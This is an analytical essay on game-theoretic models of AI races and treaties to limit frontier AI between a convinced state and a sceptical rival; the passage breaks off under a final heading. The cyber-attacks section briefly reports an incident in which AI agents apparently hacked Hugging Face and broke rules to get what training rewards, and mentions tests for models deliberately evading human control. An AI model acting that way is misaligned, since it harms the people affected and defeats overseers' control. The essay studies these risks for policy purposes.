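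Suppose B expects to lose 10 in markets and military position if A's models keep improving, on top of its earlier e of 4. B's gain from a mutual limit rises from −1.8 to 8.2, so it would sign without payment. But if A gains what B loses, A's b rises from 20 to 30 and its gain from the limit falls from 39 to 29. The two states still gain 37.2 between them, but the limit has moved 10 from A to B, as a payment would. A leader that refuses to pay its rival might object to the limit for the same reason.

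B may also want better models for its own businesses and armed forces. If this raises its b from 1 to 10, B's gain falls from 8.2 to 1.

B's interest in a limit depends largely on whether it expects the gap to grow or shrink. A state that is catching up would see a freeze as a way to keep it in second place. Patell and Guest note that rivals might expect any American advantage to be temporary, because they would eventually catch up or gain strengths elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

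The design of the limit could answer part of this concern. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that China is unlikely to accept a subordinate position in AI, but that a deal could set the same ceiling for both countries. If the ceiling were above B's best model and below A's, A would have to stop at once and would lose its lead as B caught up, so A would prefer a lower ceiling. The cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is below what developers in both countries have already used, so a state that was behind when it signed could not catch up by training a larger model.

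Of the four, this is the clearest reason to limit the development of AI rather than its use, because rules on use would not stop the leader's models from improving. But a trailing state may prefer improving its own AI to holding the leader back. If its main obstacle is a shortage of advanced chips, it could ask for an end to export controls, which would narrow the gap and let it keep its own programme.

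### Cyber-attacks and accidents

AI short of AGI could still threaten a government that has no interest in AGI, for example by helping attackers disable its power stations and hospitals. Rendall and colleagues describe AI as a potent tool for undermining cyber defences, and report warnings that it could help states or small groups invent new biological weapons. They also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that systems already break rules to get what their training rewards.

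These dangers give a sceptic good reason to care about its rival's AI. Whether they also give it reason to want limits on frontier development depends on how much of the harm would come from models that do not yet exist. Suppose B expects 10 of harm from cyber-attacks and accidents involving A's AI, 9 of it from models already in use. A cap on training would leave those models running, so it would add only 1 to B's e, and B would still lose 0.8 from a mutual limit. If a narrower agreement to share warnings and testing methods prevented 4 of the harm and imposed a burden of 1 on each side, B would gain 3 and could keep its programme.

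The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends an arrangement of this kind, with limited sharing of information about emerging threats and about ways to test for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, in AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, point out that China and the United States share an interest in human survival but diverge over relative power. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is less likely to affect relative power than giving up a programme, although a good test may reveal something about how a model works.

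The Center for American Progress draws a stronger conclusion from recent incidents, arguing that the two countries should talk about moderating the speed of frontier development because humans could lose control of the most advanced models. A state could still doubt AGI and accept this argument if it expected the next few models to be much better at breaking into computer systems, or much harder to control, than the ones it already faces. If 8 of the 10 in the example came from future models, B's e would be 12 and a mutual limit would be worth 6.2 to it, about twice as much as the narrower agreement.

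## What do formal models of an AI race say when one side cares less?

So far, we have treated the chance that a state's programme goes ahead without a deal (q) as fixed. In practice, a government decides how hard to pursue AGI partly by watching its rival, and a government that cares little about AGI will probably try less hard. With game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, we can calculate how hard each side would compete without a deal and compare the outcome with what a deal would achieve.

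Most published models of an AI race assign both states the same values. To see what they imply for a sceptical state, one has to lower that state's values and solve the game again.

### A contest for one prize

Economists call a competition a contest when both sides spend resources to win and neither gets its spending back. Suppose A and B compete to build AGI first. Winning rather than losing is worth V₁ to A and V₂ to B, and V₁ is at least as large as V₂. Each value combines b and e, because the winner gets AGI and also avoids its rival getting it.

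In the simplest contest, whoever spends more always wins. B will never spend more than V₂, so A could guarantee a win by spending slightly more. But if B expected this, it would spend nothing, and A would have wasted most of its money. If A then spent little, B could outspend it. Each side therefore has to make its spending unpredictable.

In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. A spends a random amount between 0 and V₂, with every amount equally likely. B stays out with probability 1 − V₂/V₁ and otherwise chooses its spending the same way as A. B's expected gain is zero, because any increase in its spending raises its expected winnings by the same amount. A's expected gain is V₁ − V₂. If B agreed to stand aside, A would gain the whole of V₁, so a deal would raise their combined expected gain by V₂.

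Suppose A values the prize at V₁ = 100 and B values it at V₂ = 10. A spends 5 on average. B competes one time in ten and spends 0.5 on average. B also wins 5% of the time, and because the prize is worth 90 less to B than to A, this lowers their combined payoff by another 4.5 on average. The total loss is 10. A deal would therefore avoid a larger loss than the 5.5 spent on competing, because it would also stop the prize from going to the side that values it less.

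A race to AGI may depend more on luck. In the second kind of contest, spending buys lottery tickets: if A spends x₁ and B spends x₂, A wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Each side keeps spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which gives two equations:

V₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² and V₂x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)²

The two sides therefore spend in proportion to what the prize is worth to them, and A's chance of winning is V₁/(V₁ + V₂). After their spending, A expects V₁³/(V₁ + V₂)² and B expects V₂³/(V₁ + V₂)². Subtracting both from V₁ gives the value of a deal:

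V₂(2V₁ − V₂)/(V₁ + V₂)

| V₁ | V₂ | Value of a deal if the higher spender always wins | Value of a deal if spending buys lottery odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

As B values the prize less, it will accept a smaller payment to stand aside, but a deal is also worth less to A. In the lottery with V₂ at 10, B would stand aside for less than 0.1, and A would pay up to 17.4. When V₂ is 1 and the higher spender always wins, A already expects 99 of its 100 without a deal, so a deal could gain it at most 1.

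This differs from the earlier example in which A bought B's restraint, where the surplus stayed above 60 even when B valued its programme at only 1. That example fixed q, the chance that B's programme goes ahead, at 80% however little B wanted it. In the lottery contest, B's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1% as its interest drops. The contest fits better if B's government decides how much the country spends on AGI, and the fixed q fits better if private companies would build AGI whatever the government thought of it.

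These calculations also apply to a deal in which B withdraws and A takes the prize, but a mutual limit would deny it to both. Suppose A's 100 consists of 20 it hopes to gain and 80 of harm it fears from a rival's victory, and B's value divides in the same proportion. If the higher spender always wins, two states that both value the prize at 100 would each gain 80 from a ban, because racing would use up the full value of winning. If V₂ is 10, B would gain 8 from a ban and A would lose 10. If V₂ is 1, B would gain 0.8 and A would lose 19. A therefore wants a ban when its rival is determined, but not when it expects to win easily.

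### Four payoffs in a pause

A contest model leaves out the possibility that AGI destroys the winner as well. Gan includes it in a game about a temporary pause. Two governments, with the same inputs, each choose whether to pause their frontier programmes or advance them. Survival is worth 1 to each government. The strategic advantage from advanced AI is worth another 4, which they split equally if both pause or both advance. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything else is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

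| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each government gets more by advancing, so without an agreement both advance and get 1.0 each. Each would gain 1.5 from a mutual pause, 0.9 of it from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs.

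The agreement has to deter cheating. A government that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't notice in time. If the rival does, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection in time is just enough to make honesty as good as cheating. If monitoring costs both countries the same, the one that gains less limits how much monitoring there can be, because neither will spend more on it than it gains.

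That limit becomes harder to meet over time. Both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up with the frozen leader sooner. Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause and calculates that it would need only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors then have less time to find the programme, so they must look harder. The monitoring needed costs each country about 0.86 at the start and 1.8 after two years. After about 19 months, it exceeds the gain of 1.5 and the agreement stops being worthwhile.

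Gan considers countries with unequal prospects. If the leader would get 55% of control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. The agreement then fails after about 11 months, or after 3 months if the leader would get 60%. But both countries still value control equally, at 4. Gan chose that number for illustration and says no evidence supports it.

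### Lowering one country's interest in control

Suppose B values control at 0.5 instead of 4, while A, the leader, still values it at 4 and nothing else changes. Gan does not try this case, so the figures below are new calculations from Gan's formulas. The last two columns compare a mutual pause with no agreement, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| B's value of control | Both pause (C) | B advances alone (T) | Both advance (R) | B pauses alone (S) | B without a deal | B's gain | A's gain |
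|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | advances | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | advances | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | pauses | 0.775 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.6 | pauses | 0.325 | −0.7 |

In the last row, B pauses with or without a deal. If A pauses, B gets 0.925 by pausing too and 0.4 by advancing. If A advances, B gets 0.6 by pausing and −0.05 by advancing. A can therefore expect to advance alone, which gives it 3.2. A mutual pause would lower A's payoff by 0.7 and raise B's by only 0.325, so A would be worse off even if B handed over its entire gain.

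B could not make A keep such an agreement either. In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating restarts its own programme only if the control it would recover is worth more than the extra cost and danger. With these inputs, it must value control above 2.67. B's value is too low, so B would keep pausing even after discovering that A had cheated, and A would know this in advance.

The same threshold explains why A's gain drops from 1.5 to −0.7 partway down the table. A benefits from a mutual pause only if B would otherwise race, and once B's interest falls below 2.67, B holds back even without a pause. This is the same additionality problem as in the earlier case, where both states lost because B would probably have stopped anyway, but here B stops because of its own low valuation.

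A little scepticism, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to sustain. If B values control at 3, it still races without an agreement, so A still wants one. But B has less reason to cheat, so monitoring can deter it if inspectors have at least 4.6 months to find a secret programme, compared with 6.9 months in Gan's original example. Inspectors would still have 5.7 months after two years, so the agreement would last longer than the 19 months Gan calculates for two equally interested countries.

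These results depend on how A weighs danger against control. If A valued its survival at more than 8 instead of 1, it would rather pause than advance alone. But it would then pause whether or not B raced, so it would not need a deal.

The results also depend on whether a pause is permanent. In Gan's game, two countries that pause keep their equal shares of control, worth 2 to A, presumably because they expect to build advanced AI later. If they gave up that prospect permanently, each would get 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, less than the 1.0 from racing, so even two equally convinced countries would refuse. If B valued control at 0.5, it would gain 0.1 from permanent restraint, but A would lose 2.5. As in the contest, most of the gain comes from pursuing the prize more carefully rather than giving it up.

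Finally, in the game A can only pause or advance at full speed, but a leader with no serious rival could also go slowly. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gan simulates a leading country whose companies all follow one rule on what share of computing power goes into making models more capable. With no foreign rival, they would choose 0.06%, and the risk of catastrophe would be 6%, compared with 75% at full speed. At 0.06%, a foreign follower that was racing would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead, they would have to use at least 0.85%, and the worldwide risk would be 72%. The scenario assumes the 75% risk rather than estimating it, but the comparison suggests that a convinced state with an indifferent rival could make itself much safer without an agreement.

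### Races where danger is the only cost

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, teams compete to build a powerful AI system and choose how much care to take, and more care slows them down. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the model showed that competition leads teams to skimp on safety and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon note that the model leaves out players' reasons for investing in the race.

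*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint, models states as choosing between pausing and racing, rather than choosing how much care to take. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale, so a harm of 5 means that losing control of superintelligence would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good.

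Two thresholds determine what a state does. If its rival pauses, the state also pauses as long as

cost ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

If its rival races, the state pauses only if

cost ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner. The rival's chance of winning is calculated as if both states made the same choice. For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

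The preprint describes four possible outcomes, or "worlds". In "Preemption", the cost is below both thresholds (below 1.6 for the two equal states), and both states race. In "Trust", between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. In "Safe Harmony", above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. "Subversion" requires one state to be ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time, then at a cost between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. According to the preprint, Preemption and Safe Harmony match the findings of the 2016 model, and the other two are new.

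Both states in this model assign the same harm to catastrophe. The preprint conjectures that different beliefs would matter but leaves them to future work. They would matter in at least one way, because each state's thresholds depend on its own estimate of the harm. Suppose two equally capable states put the harm at 10 and 0.5. The first pauses whatever happens, and the second races whatever happens. The second then wins about 82% of the time, with a 15% chance of catastrophe each time it does. For a state that fears superintelligence, the worst kind of partner is therefore a rival that wants it and dismisses the danger.

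In this model, a state that doubts anyone will ever build superintelligence makes the same choice as a state that is certain someone will. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the value of winning, the value of losing and the harm from a catastrophe all shrink by the same factor, so its thresholds don't move. This happens because the model includes no expense for running a programme, only the danger it creates. Gan's game subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff for developing and 0.2 for pausing, and this difference is enough to make an uninterested country drop out.

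When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins. In the formulas, σ only adds uncertainty about which state will build superintelligence, although the preprint describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A mutual pause is therefore closer to an agreement to build superintelligence safely than to an agreement not to build it.

### Beliefs about when AGI will arrive

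Abraham and colleagues model a simpler version of the same choice, in which two countries compete and one of them is certain to develop AGI. Each either keeps a steady pace or accelerates and neglects safety. If either accelerates, both face the risk of catastrophe. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40. A country that accelerates while its rival stays steady raises its chance of being first from 50% to, say, 70%, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12.

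If the harm from a catastrophe is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If it is above 12, it is also stable for both to keep a steady pace, but only if each expects the other to do so. When one country accelerates, the other gains nothing by holding back, because it suffers the harm either way. A state that multiplied all of these figures by a small chance of AGI would again make the same decision.

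Beliefs about timing come in when Abraham and colleagues repeat the game over many rounds. In each round there is a chance, p, that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI, and these may differ with the pace they choose. If both have been going steadily, neither wants to accelerate as long as

((1 − p)/p) × (12 − cost of catastrophe) < extra return per round from a steady pace

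Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 2 and a steady pace earns 1 more per round, perhaps because it leaves more money and computing power for products. A country that puts p at 0.8 expects AGI in about five rounds. The left side is 2.5, so the country accelerates. A country that puts p at 0.95 expects AGI in about twenty rounds. The left side is about 0.5, so the country keeps a steady pace. Ordinary returns matter less to a country the sooner it expects AGI.

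Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same p and leave differing perceptions to later work. If A put p at 0.8 and B put it at 0.95, A would accelerate whatever B did. Matching A would be worth 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 to B in a typical round. But if a steady pace still earned higher ordinary returns, B would lose about 0.95 in those returns by accelerating, so it would stay steady. A would then race alone, as in the version of Gan's game where B is uninterested.

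Long timelines don't always lead to restraint, though. If accelerating earns more in the meantime by producing better products, a country that expects AGI to be very distant will accelerate for ordinary business reasons, even if it would dread AGI when it came. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 20 and accelerating earns 1 more per round. A country that puts p at 0.8 will keep a steady pace because it fears catastrophe, while one that puts p at 0.95 will accelerate. In this case the country that expects AGI later is the one that needs persuading to slow down, and the compensation it would need depends on the profits it would lose from its next few models.

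The repeated game also allows for punishment. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement in which both countries go steadily, and both accelerate for good if either breaks it. They assume that a country would rather accelerate than go steadily once its rival accelerates. In the example above, B would not, so A has no reason to fear B's threat to accelerate.

Root (2026) analyses several versions of the race in a RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that including cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

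### When both sides fear superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* bases its case for restraint on what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each state most prefers that both hold back, and will race only if it expects the other to race. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state that is sure its rival is holding back is not tempted to cheat, so reliable verification might be enough to prevent a race.

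Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who favour racing, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that, if so, a race would threaten every participant. A rival might attack before the project was complete. The developer might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if it kept control, whoever ran the system could dominate the country that built it, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

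Katzke and Futerman assume that both states understand what is at stake, which a sceptical rival would not. They acknowledge that a state could race without a serious risk of war if its adversaries did not know how important superintelligence was. B's scepticism would therefore make the race safer for A by removing one of the three dangers. Either of the other two could still lead A to hold back, but neither depends on what B does. A would not need to inspect B's data centres to avoid losing control of its own system.

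A might not be able to rely on this for long. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, so B would see A spending enormous sums on something B considered unlikely to work. B might conclude that A was wasting its money, or wonder whether A knew something B didn't.

### A race already under way

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result than the other models. When a catastrophe would hit every player equally and the winner takes nearly everything, A deploys AGI even if it expects the result to be worse than if nobody had deployed. If A waits, B may deploy first, and A would then suffer either B's dominance or B's catastrophe. The catastrophe would harm A equally whether A leads or follows, so it cancels out of A's decision. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and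 making the catastrophe worse widens that region. Economists usually expect investors to delay an irreversible decision longer the worse a mistake could be, but that logic fails under these conditions.

Abraham and colleagues find that countries can cooperate if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, which seems to contradict Tan's result. Tan's explanation is that they model the moment before the race begins, when each country can still hope the other will hold back, whereas Tan starts with the race in progress and treats the rival's acceleration as given.

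Such a race happens only if the rival is trying to win. If A learned that B thought AGI worthless and had no plans to build it, A could avoid a catastrophe by waiting, and would again have the ordinary reasons to delay. Tan proposes escaping the suicide region by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or by sharing the prize so that being first matters less. A state convinced of AGI's value would have much less need of either remedy if it knew that its rival was a sceptic.

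## Does it matter whether the rivals differ in aims or in forecasts?

A state may give AGI little weight because it wants other things or because it does not expect AGI to arrive. In either case, it might ask for the same small concession in return for stopping its frontier programme. The difference matters later, because only a forecast can turn out to be wrong.

### Swapping fruit and betting on oil

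Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades that look identical. In one, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple, which leaves each with two of the fruit they prefer.

Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, while Bill puts the chance at one in three. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if it does and Bill will take both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with about $1.33.

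Alice and Bob both have more of what they like, and no later discovery about the price of oil or anything else will change that. Ann and Bill still have only two dollars between them. They can't both be right about the odds, and one of them will lose a dollar.

A sceptical state's low valuation can come from its aims or its forecasts. In the earlier example, A expected harm of 80 from B's programme, and B expected to gain 1 from it. Suppose A's 80 comes from a 50% chance that AGI is feasible and harm of 160 if B builds it. B might agree with A about the chance but have so little use for AGI that it would be worth only 2. Or B might think AGI would be worth 100 but put the chance at 1%. For simplicity, suppose also that B's programme would certainly go ahead without a deal, and that A pays B 10 to stop.

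| | B doesn't want AGI | B doesn't expect AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI would be worth to B | 2 | 100 |
| B's estimate of the chance | 50% | 1% |
| What B expects to gain from its programme | 1 | 1 |
| B's result if AGI proves feasible | 8 ahead | 90 behind |
| B's result if AGI proves impossible | 10 ahead | 10 ahead |

If B accepts A's payment to limit frontier AI because it doesn't want AGI, it gains whether or not AGI proves possible. But if B accepts because it doesn't expect AGI, it could lose far more than A paid should that forecast be wrong.

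*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) gives an example closer to the case where rivals differ in forecasts. A woman sells a ring for $100 to a man who thinks it will let him see the future. She thinks the ring is useless, and would keep it if she shared his belief. A state that thinks AGI is impossible would likewise be selling a promise not to build something it thinks nobody can build.

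Real sceptics may have both reasons, as China seems to on Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account.

### A limit with a trigger

States that disagree about the future can still make a contingent agreement, whose obligations begin only if a stated event occurs, as in the electronics company sale that Lax and Sebenius describe.

Suppose B promises to halt its frontier programme if an AI model shows a stated capability, such as doing the work of an AI research team without supervision. Halting would then lose B 100 and gain A 60. B puts the chance of this at 2%, so it expects to lose 2. A puts it at 50%, so it expects to gain 30. Any payment from A to B between 2 and 30 at signing would leave both better off by their own estimates. If A pays 10, A expects to gain 20 and B expects to gain 8.

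A trigger is especially useful to a state that doubts that AGI is coming but wants better models for its factories and offices. If an immediate halt would also cost B 15 in ordinary business gains, B would want at least 17 to accept it. With the trigger, B expects to keep those gains, and its minimum price stays close to 2.

Holden Karnofsky describes a similar arrangement in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to putting certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model.

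Karnofsky thinks a commitment to add protections if tests find a certain capability could appeal both to people who expect that capability soon and to people who think it may never come. The first group would expect protections before long, and the second would expect to do little more than run tests. Neither group has to pay the other to agree, because the first sees the commitment as valuable and the second sees it as a small burden.

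*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty between states. To train a model with more than a set amount of compute, developers would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A government that doubted the risks could sign expecting no pause.

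### Choosing the trigger

A contingent agreement needs a trigger that both sides will recognise. Compute is relatively easy to measure, and Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP in earlier proposals for international agreements, but developers have already passed all of them. If an agreement used one of these thresholds, the two sides could not disagree about whether it would be crossed, so B would count everything it would lose under the limit and demand much more in return.

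A dangerous capability is closer to what A fears, but it is harder to test for. In Karnofsky's example, the ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which nobody could safely do. Testers therefore rely on easier tasks, such as questions about biology. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

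This matters to B because its losses depend on the test result. Suppose the test wrongly reports the capability 5% of the time when it is absent. The chance that B will have to halt then rises from 2% to about 7%, and B's minimum price from 2 to 6.9. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, in which protections start when tests show that the capability is near. That would make the agreement safer for A but increase B's expected loss. A's worry is that the test will miss the capability, because a model that seems incapable may succeed with different prompts or better tools.

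The two states could instead start the limit at once and let later events end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit. START had a term of 15 years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. An AI limit might end after a period without AI-related incidents. B would expect such a limit to end soon and A would expect it to last, so their forecasts would again help them to agree. But the limit would restrict B from the first day, so a sceptic would probably prefer one that starts only after a trigger.

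### What an eager offer reveals

So far, the assumption has been that A and B keep their forecasts while they bargain. But if A offers a lot of money to guard against something that B thinks will never happen, B may wonder what A knows and change its forecast.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses an urn to show how people's stated opinions can reveal what they have seen. The urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even.

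Someone who drew black will say even, because the other person probably drew black too and the total number of whites is probably zero. Someone who drew white will say odd. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too, and both will change their minds.

Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities before seeing any private evidence. If both revise their estimates correctly, and their current estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on), then those estimates must be equal.

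In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade. If people with the same prior have already made every trade that suits them, private news gives them no reason to trade again. Each would ask what the other had learned that made the trade attractive.

The contingent agreement can fail in this way. Suppose A and B both start with a 10% estimate that the capability is coming. B would expect to lose 10 by halting, and the halt would be worth only 6 to A, so they have no reason to make a deal. Each then gets private evidence from its own laboratories. A's result is nine times as likely if the capability is coming as if it isn't, which raises A's estimate to 50%. B's result is discouraging and lowers its estimate to 2%. There now seems to be room for a deal, and A offers 10.

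B can reason about the offer in three steps:

1. If A's result had been equally strong in the other direction, A would put the chance at about 1% and would pay no more than 0.7.
2. A has offered 10, so its result must have been encouraging.
3. When B combines A's evidence with its own, the chance is about 15.5%, not 2%.

B now expects to lose 15.5 by halting, so it refuses. A can learn from B in the same way. If B's result had been encouraging, B would have wanted about 38, so any sign that it might accept 10 means its result was discouraging. A's estimate then falls from 50% to 15.5%, and A will pay at most 9.3. B wants at least 15.5, so they cannot agree on a price.

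If A has misjudged B's plans, its offer could start the programme it was meant to prevent. Suppose the programme would cost B 5 to run and would be worth 100 if the capability appeared. If B puts the chance of that at 2%, it expects only 2 from the programme and would not run it. If A's offer raised B's estimate to 15.5%, B would expect 15.5 and go ahead.

B's reasoning works only if B knows what the limit is worth to A. If A might lose 1,000 because of the capability, it would pay up to 12 even after a discouraging result, so B could infer nothing about A's evidence from an offer of 10. B could attribute A's eagerness to fear. Either side might also lie about its beliefs, A to alarm B and B to get a higher price.

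### When the priors differ

Aumann's result does not apply if the two states started with different priors. Suppose A's officials have always expected AGI because they trust the long-run trend in computing power, while B's have always expected current methods to fall short. If B already knows A's view, an offer of 10 doesn't surprise B or give it a reason to change its mind. Each state can know exactly what the other thinks, continue to disagree about AGI, and still sign the agreement.

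Gilboa and colleagues take the huge volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people hold different beliefs despite these theorems. They also point out that nobody can calculate the chance of a war the way one can for a fair coin toss. The same is true of AGI, since there are no past cases to count. Informed people also still disagree about AI progress, even though much of the evidence is public. Differing priors therefore probably explain much of the disagreement about AGI, although a government with access to unreleased models may know things that its rival doesn't.

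If the two states have private evidence as well as different priors, some deals are still possible. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* finds that under these conditions each person will bet only at sufficiently favourable odds, and will refuse to bet either way at odds in between. B would similarly want a margin to protect itself against what A might know. If B thought that A was three times as likely to make an eager offer when the capability was coming as when it was not, B's estimate would rise from 2% to about 6%. Its minimum price would also roughly triple, but would remain well below the 30 that A would pay.

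### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose the offer does not sway B and the two governments sign. Economists usually count a deal as an improvement if everyone involved prefers it, an idea known as the Pareto principle. Mongin argues that this shared preference is not enough when people's reasons for it conflict.

In Mongin's example, an international organisation will build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour if the people of the poor country want it. Some hope the bridge will bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life ends. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and think the bridge will only make things a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but they disagree both about what it will do and about what would be good. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks the organisation should not treat it as a reason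 to build.

A conditional treaty between A and B could have the same structure. A wants B's frontier programme to stop and signs because it expects the trigger to take effect, while B wants to continue and signs because it expects that the trigger never will. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Mongin argues that the people's agreement does not show that the bridge is a good idea, though it may be one. An international body deciding whether to support the treaty would likewise need some reason beyond the two signatures.

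Gilboa and colleagues offer a way to tell a bet from a real improvement. Everyone involved must prefer the deal by their own estimates, and there must also be at least one set of probabilities that would make the deal attractive to all of them if they shared it. Nobody has to hold those probabilities.

A deal to fund a start-up can pass this test. Agnes needs $1 million to launch a company that would be worth $10 million if it succeeded. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30% and offers the money in return for half of the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was 50%. Ann and Bill's bet on oil fails the test because Ann expects to gain only if the chance is above one half, and Bill only if it is below.

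The contingent agreement also fails. If A pays B 10, A expects to gain only if it puts the chance of the capability above 16.7%, and B only if it puts the chance below 10%. Changing the payment does not help, because if the capability appears, B loses 100 by halting and A gains only 60, a combined loss of 40. Both can expect to gain only because they disagree about how likely that loss is.

People who bet their own money may not care about this. But Gilboa and colleagues, writing about financial markets, think the case for restricting bets is especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. A government that signs a treaty is in a similar position, because its citizens bear the loss if its forecast is wrong.

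### Outcomes missing from the sums

The test can give a different answer if the negotiators count more of the possible outcomes. Suppose B's halt would also spare other countries harm of 50. Added to A's 60, that would make the limit worth 110 if the capability appeared, more than B would lose by halting. The other countries could contribute to the payment, and the deal would no longer depend on a disagreement about the odds.

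B may also have left out a danger to itself. Suppose that if the capability appeared, B would have a 20% chance of losing control of its system and suffering harm of 1,000. By halting, B would give up benefits worth 100 but avoid an expected loss of 200. If both governments believed this, both would want the limit, so the agreement would pass the test.

Gilboa and colleagues admit that anyone can make a bad deal pass their test by adding a far-fetched outcome in which it makes everyone blissfully happy, since the test allows people to imagine that this outcome is likely. In 2012, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed an alternative that considers only beliefs lying between those the parties hold. If neither government thought that B could lose control of its system, this alternative would ignore the possibility.

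Gilboa and colleagues reply that when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them may be. This reply is stronger for AI than for most trades. Scher and colleagues report that many experts take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, so loss of control is an existing concern, not one invented to defend the treaty.

### Using each side's forecast

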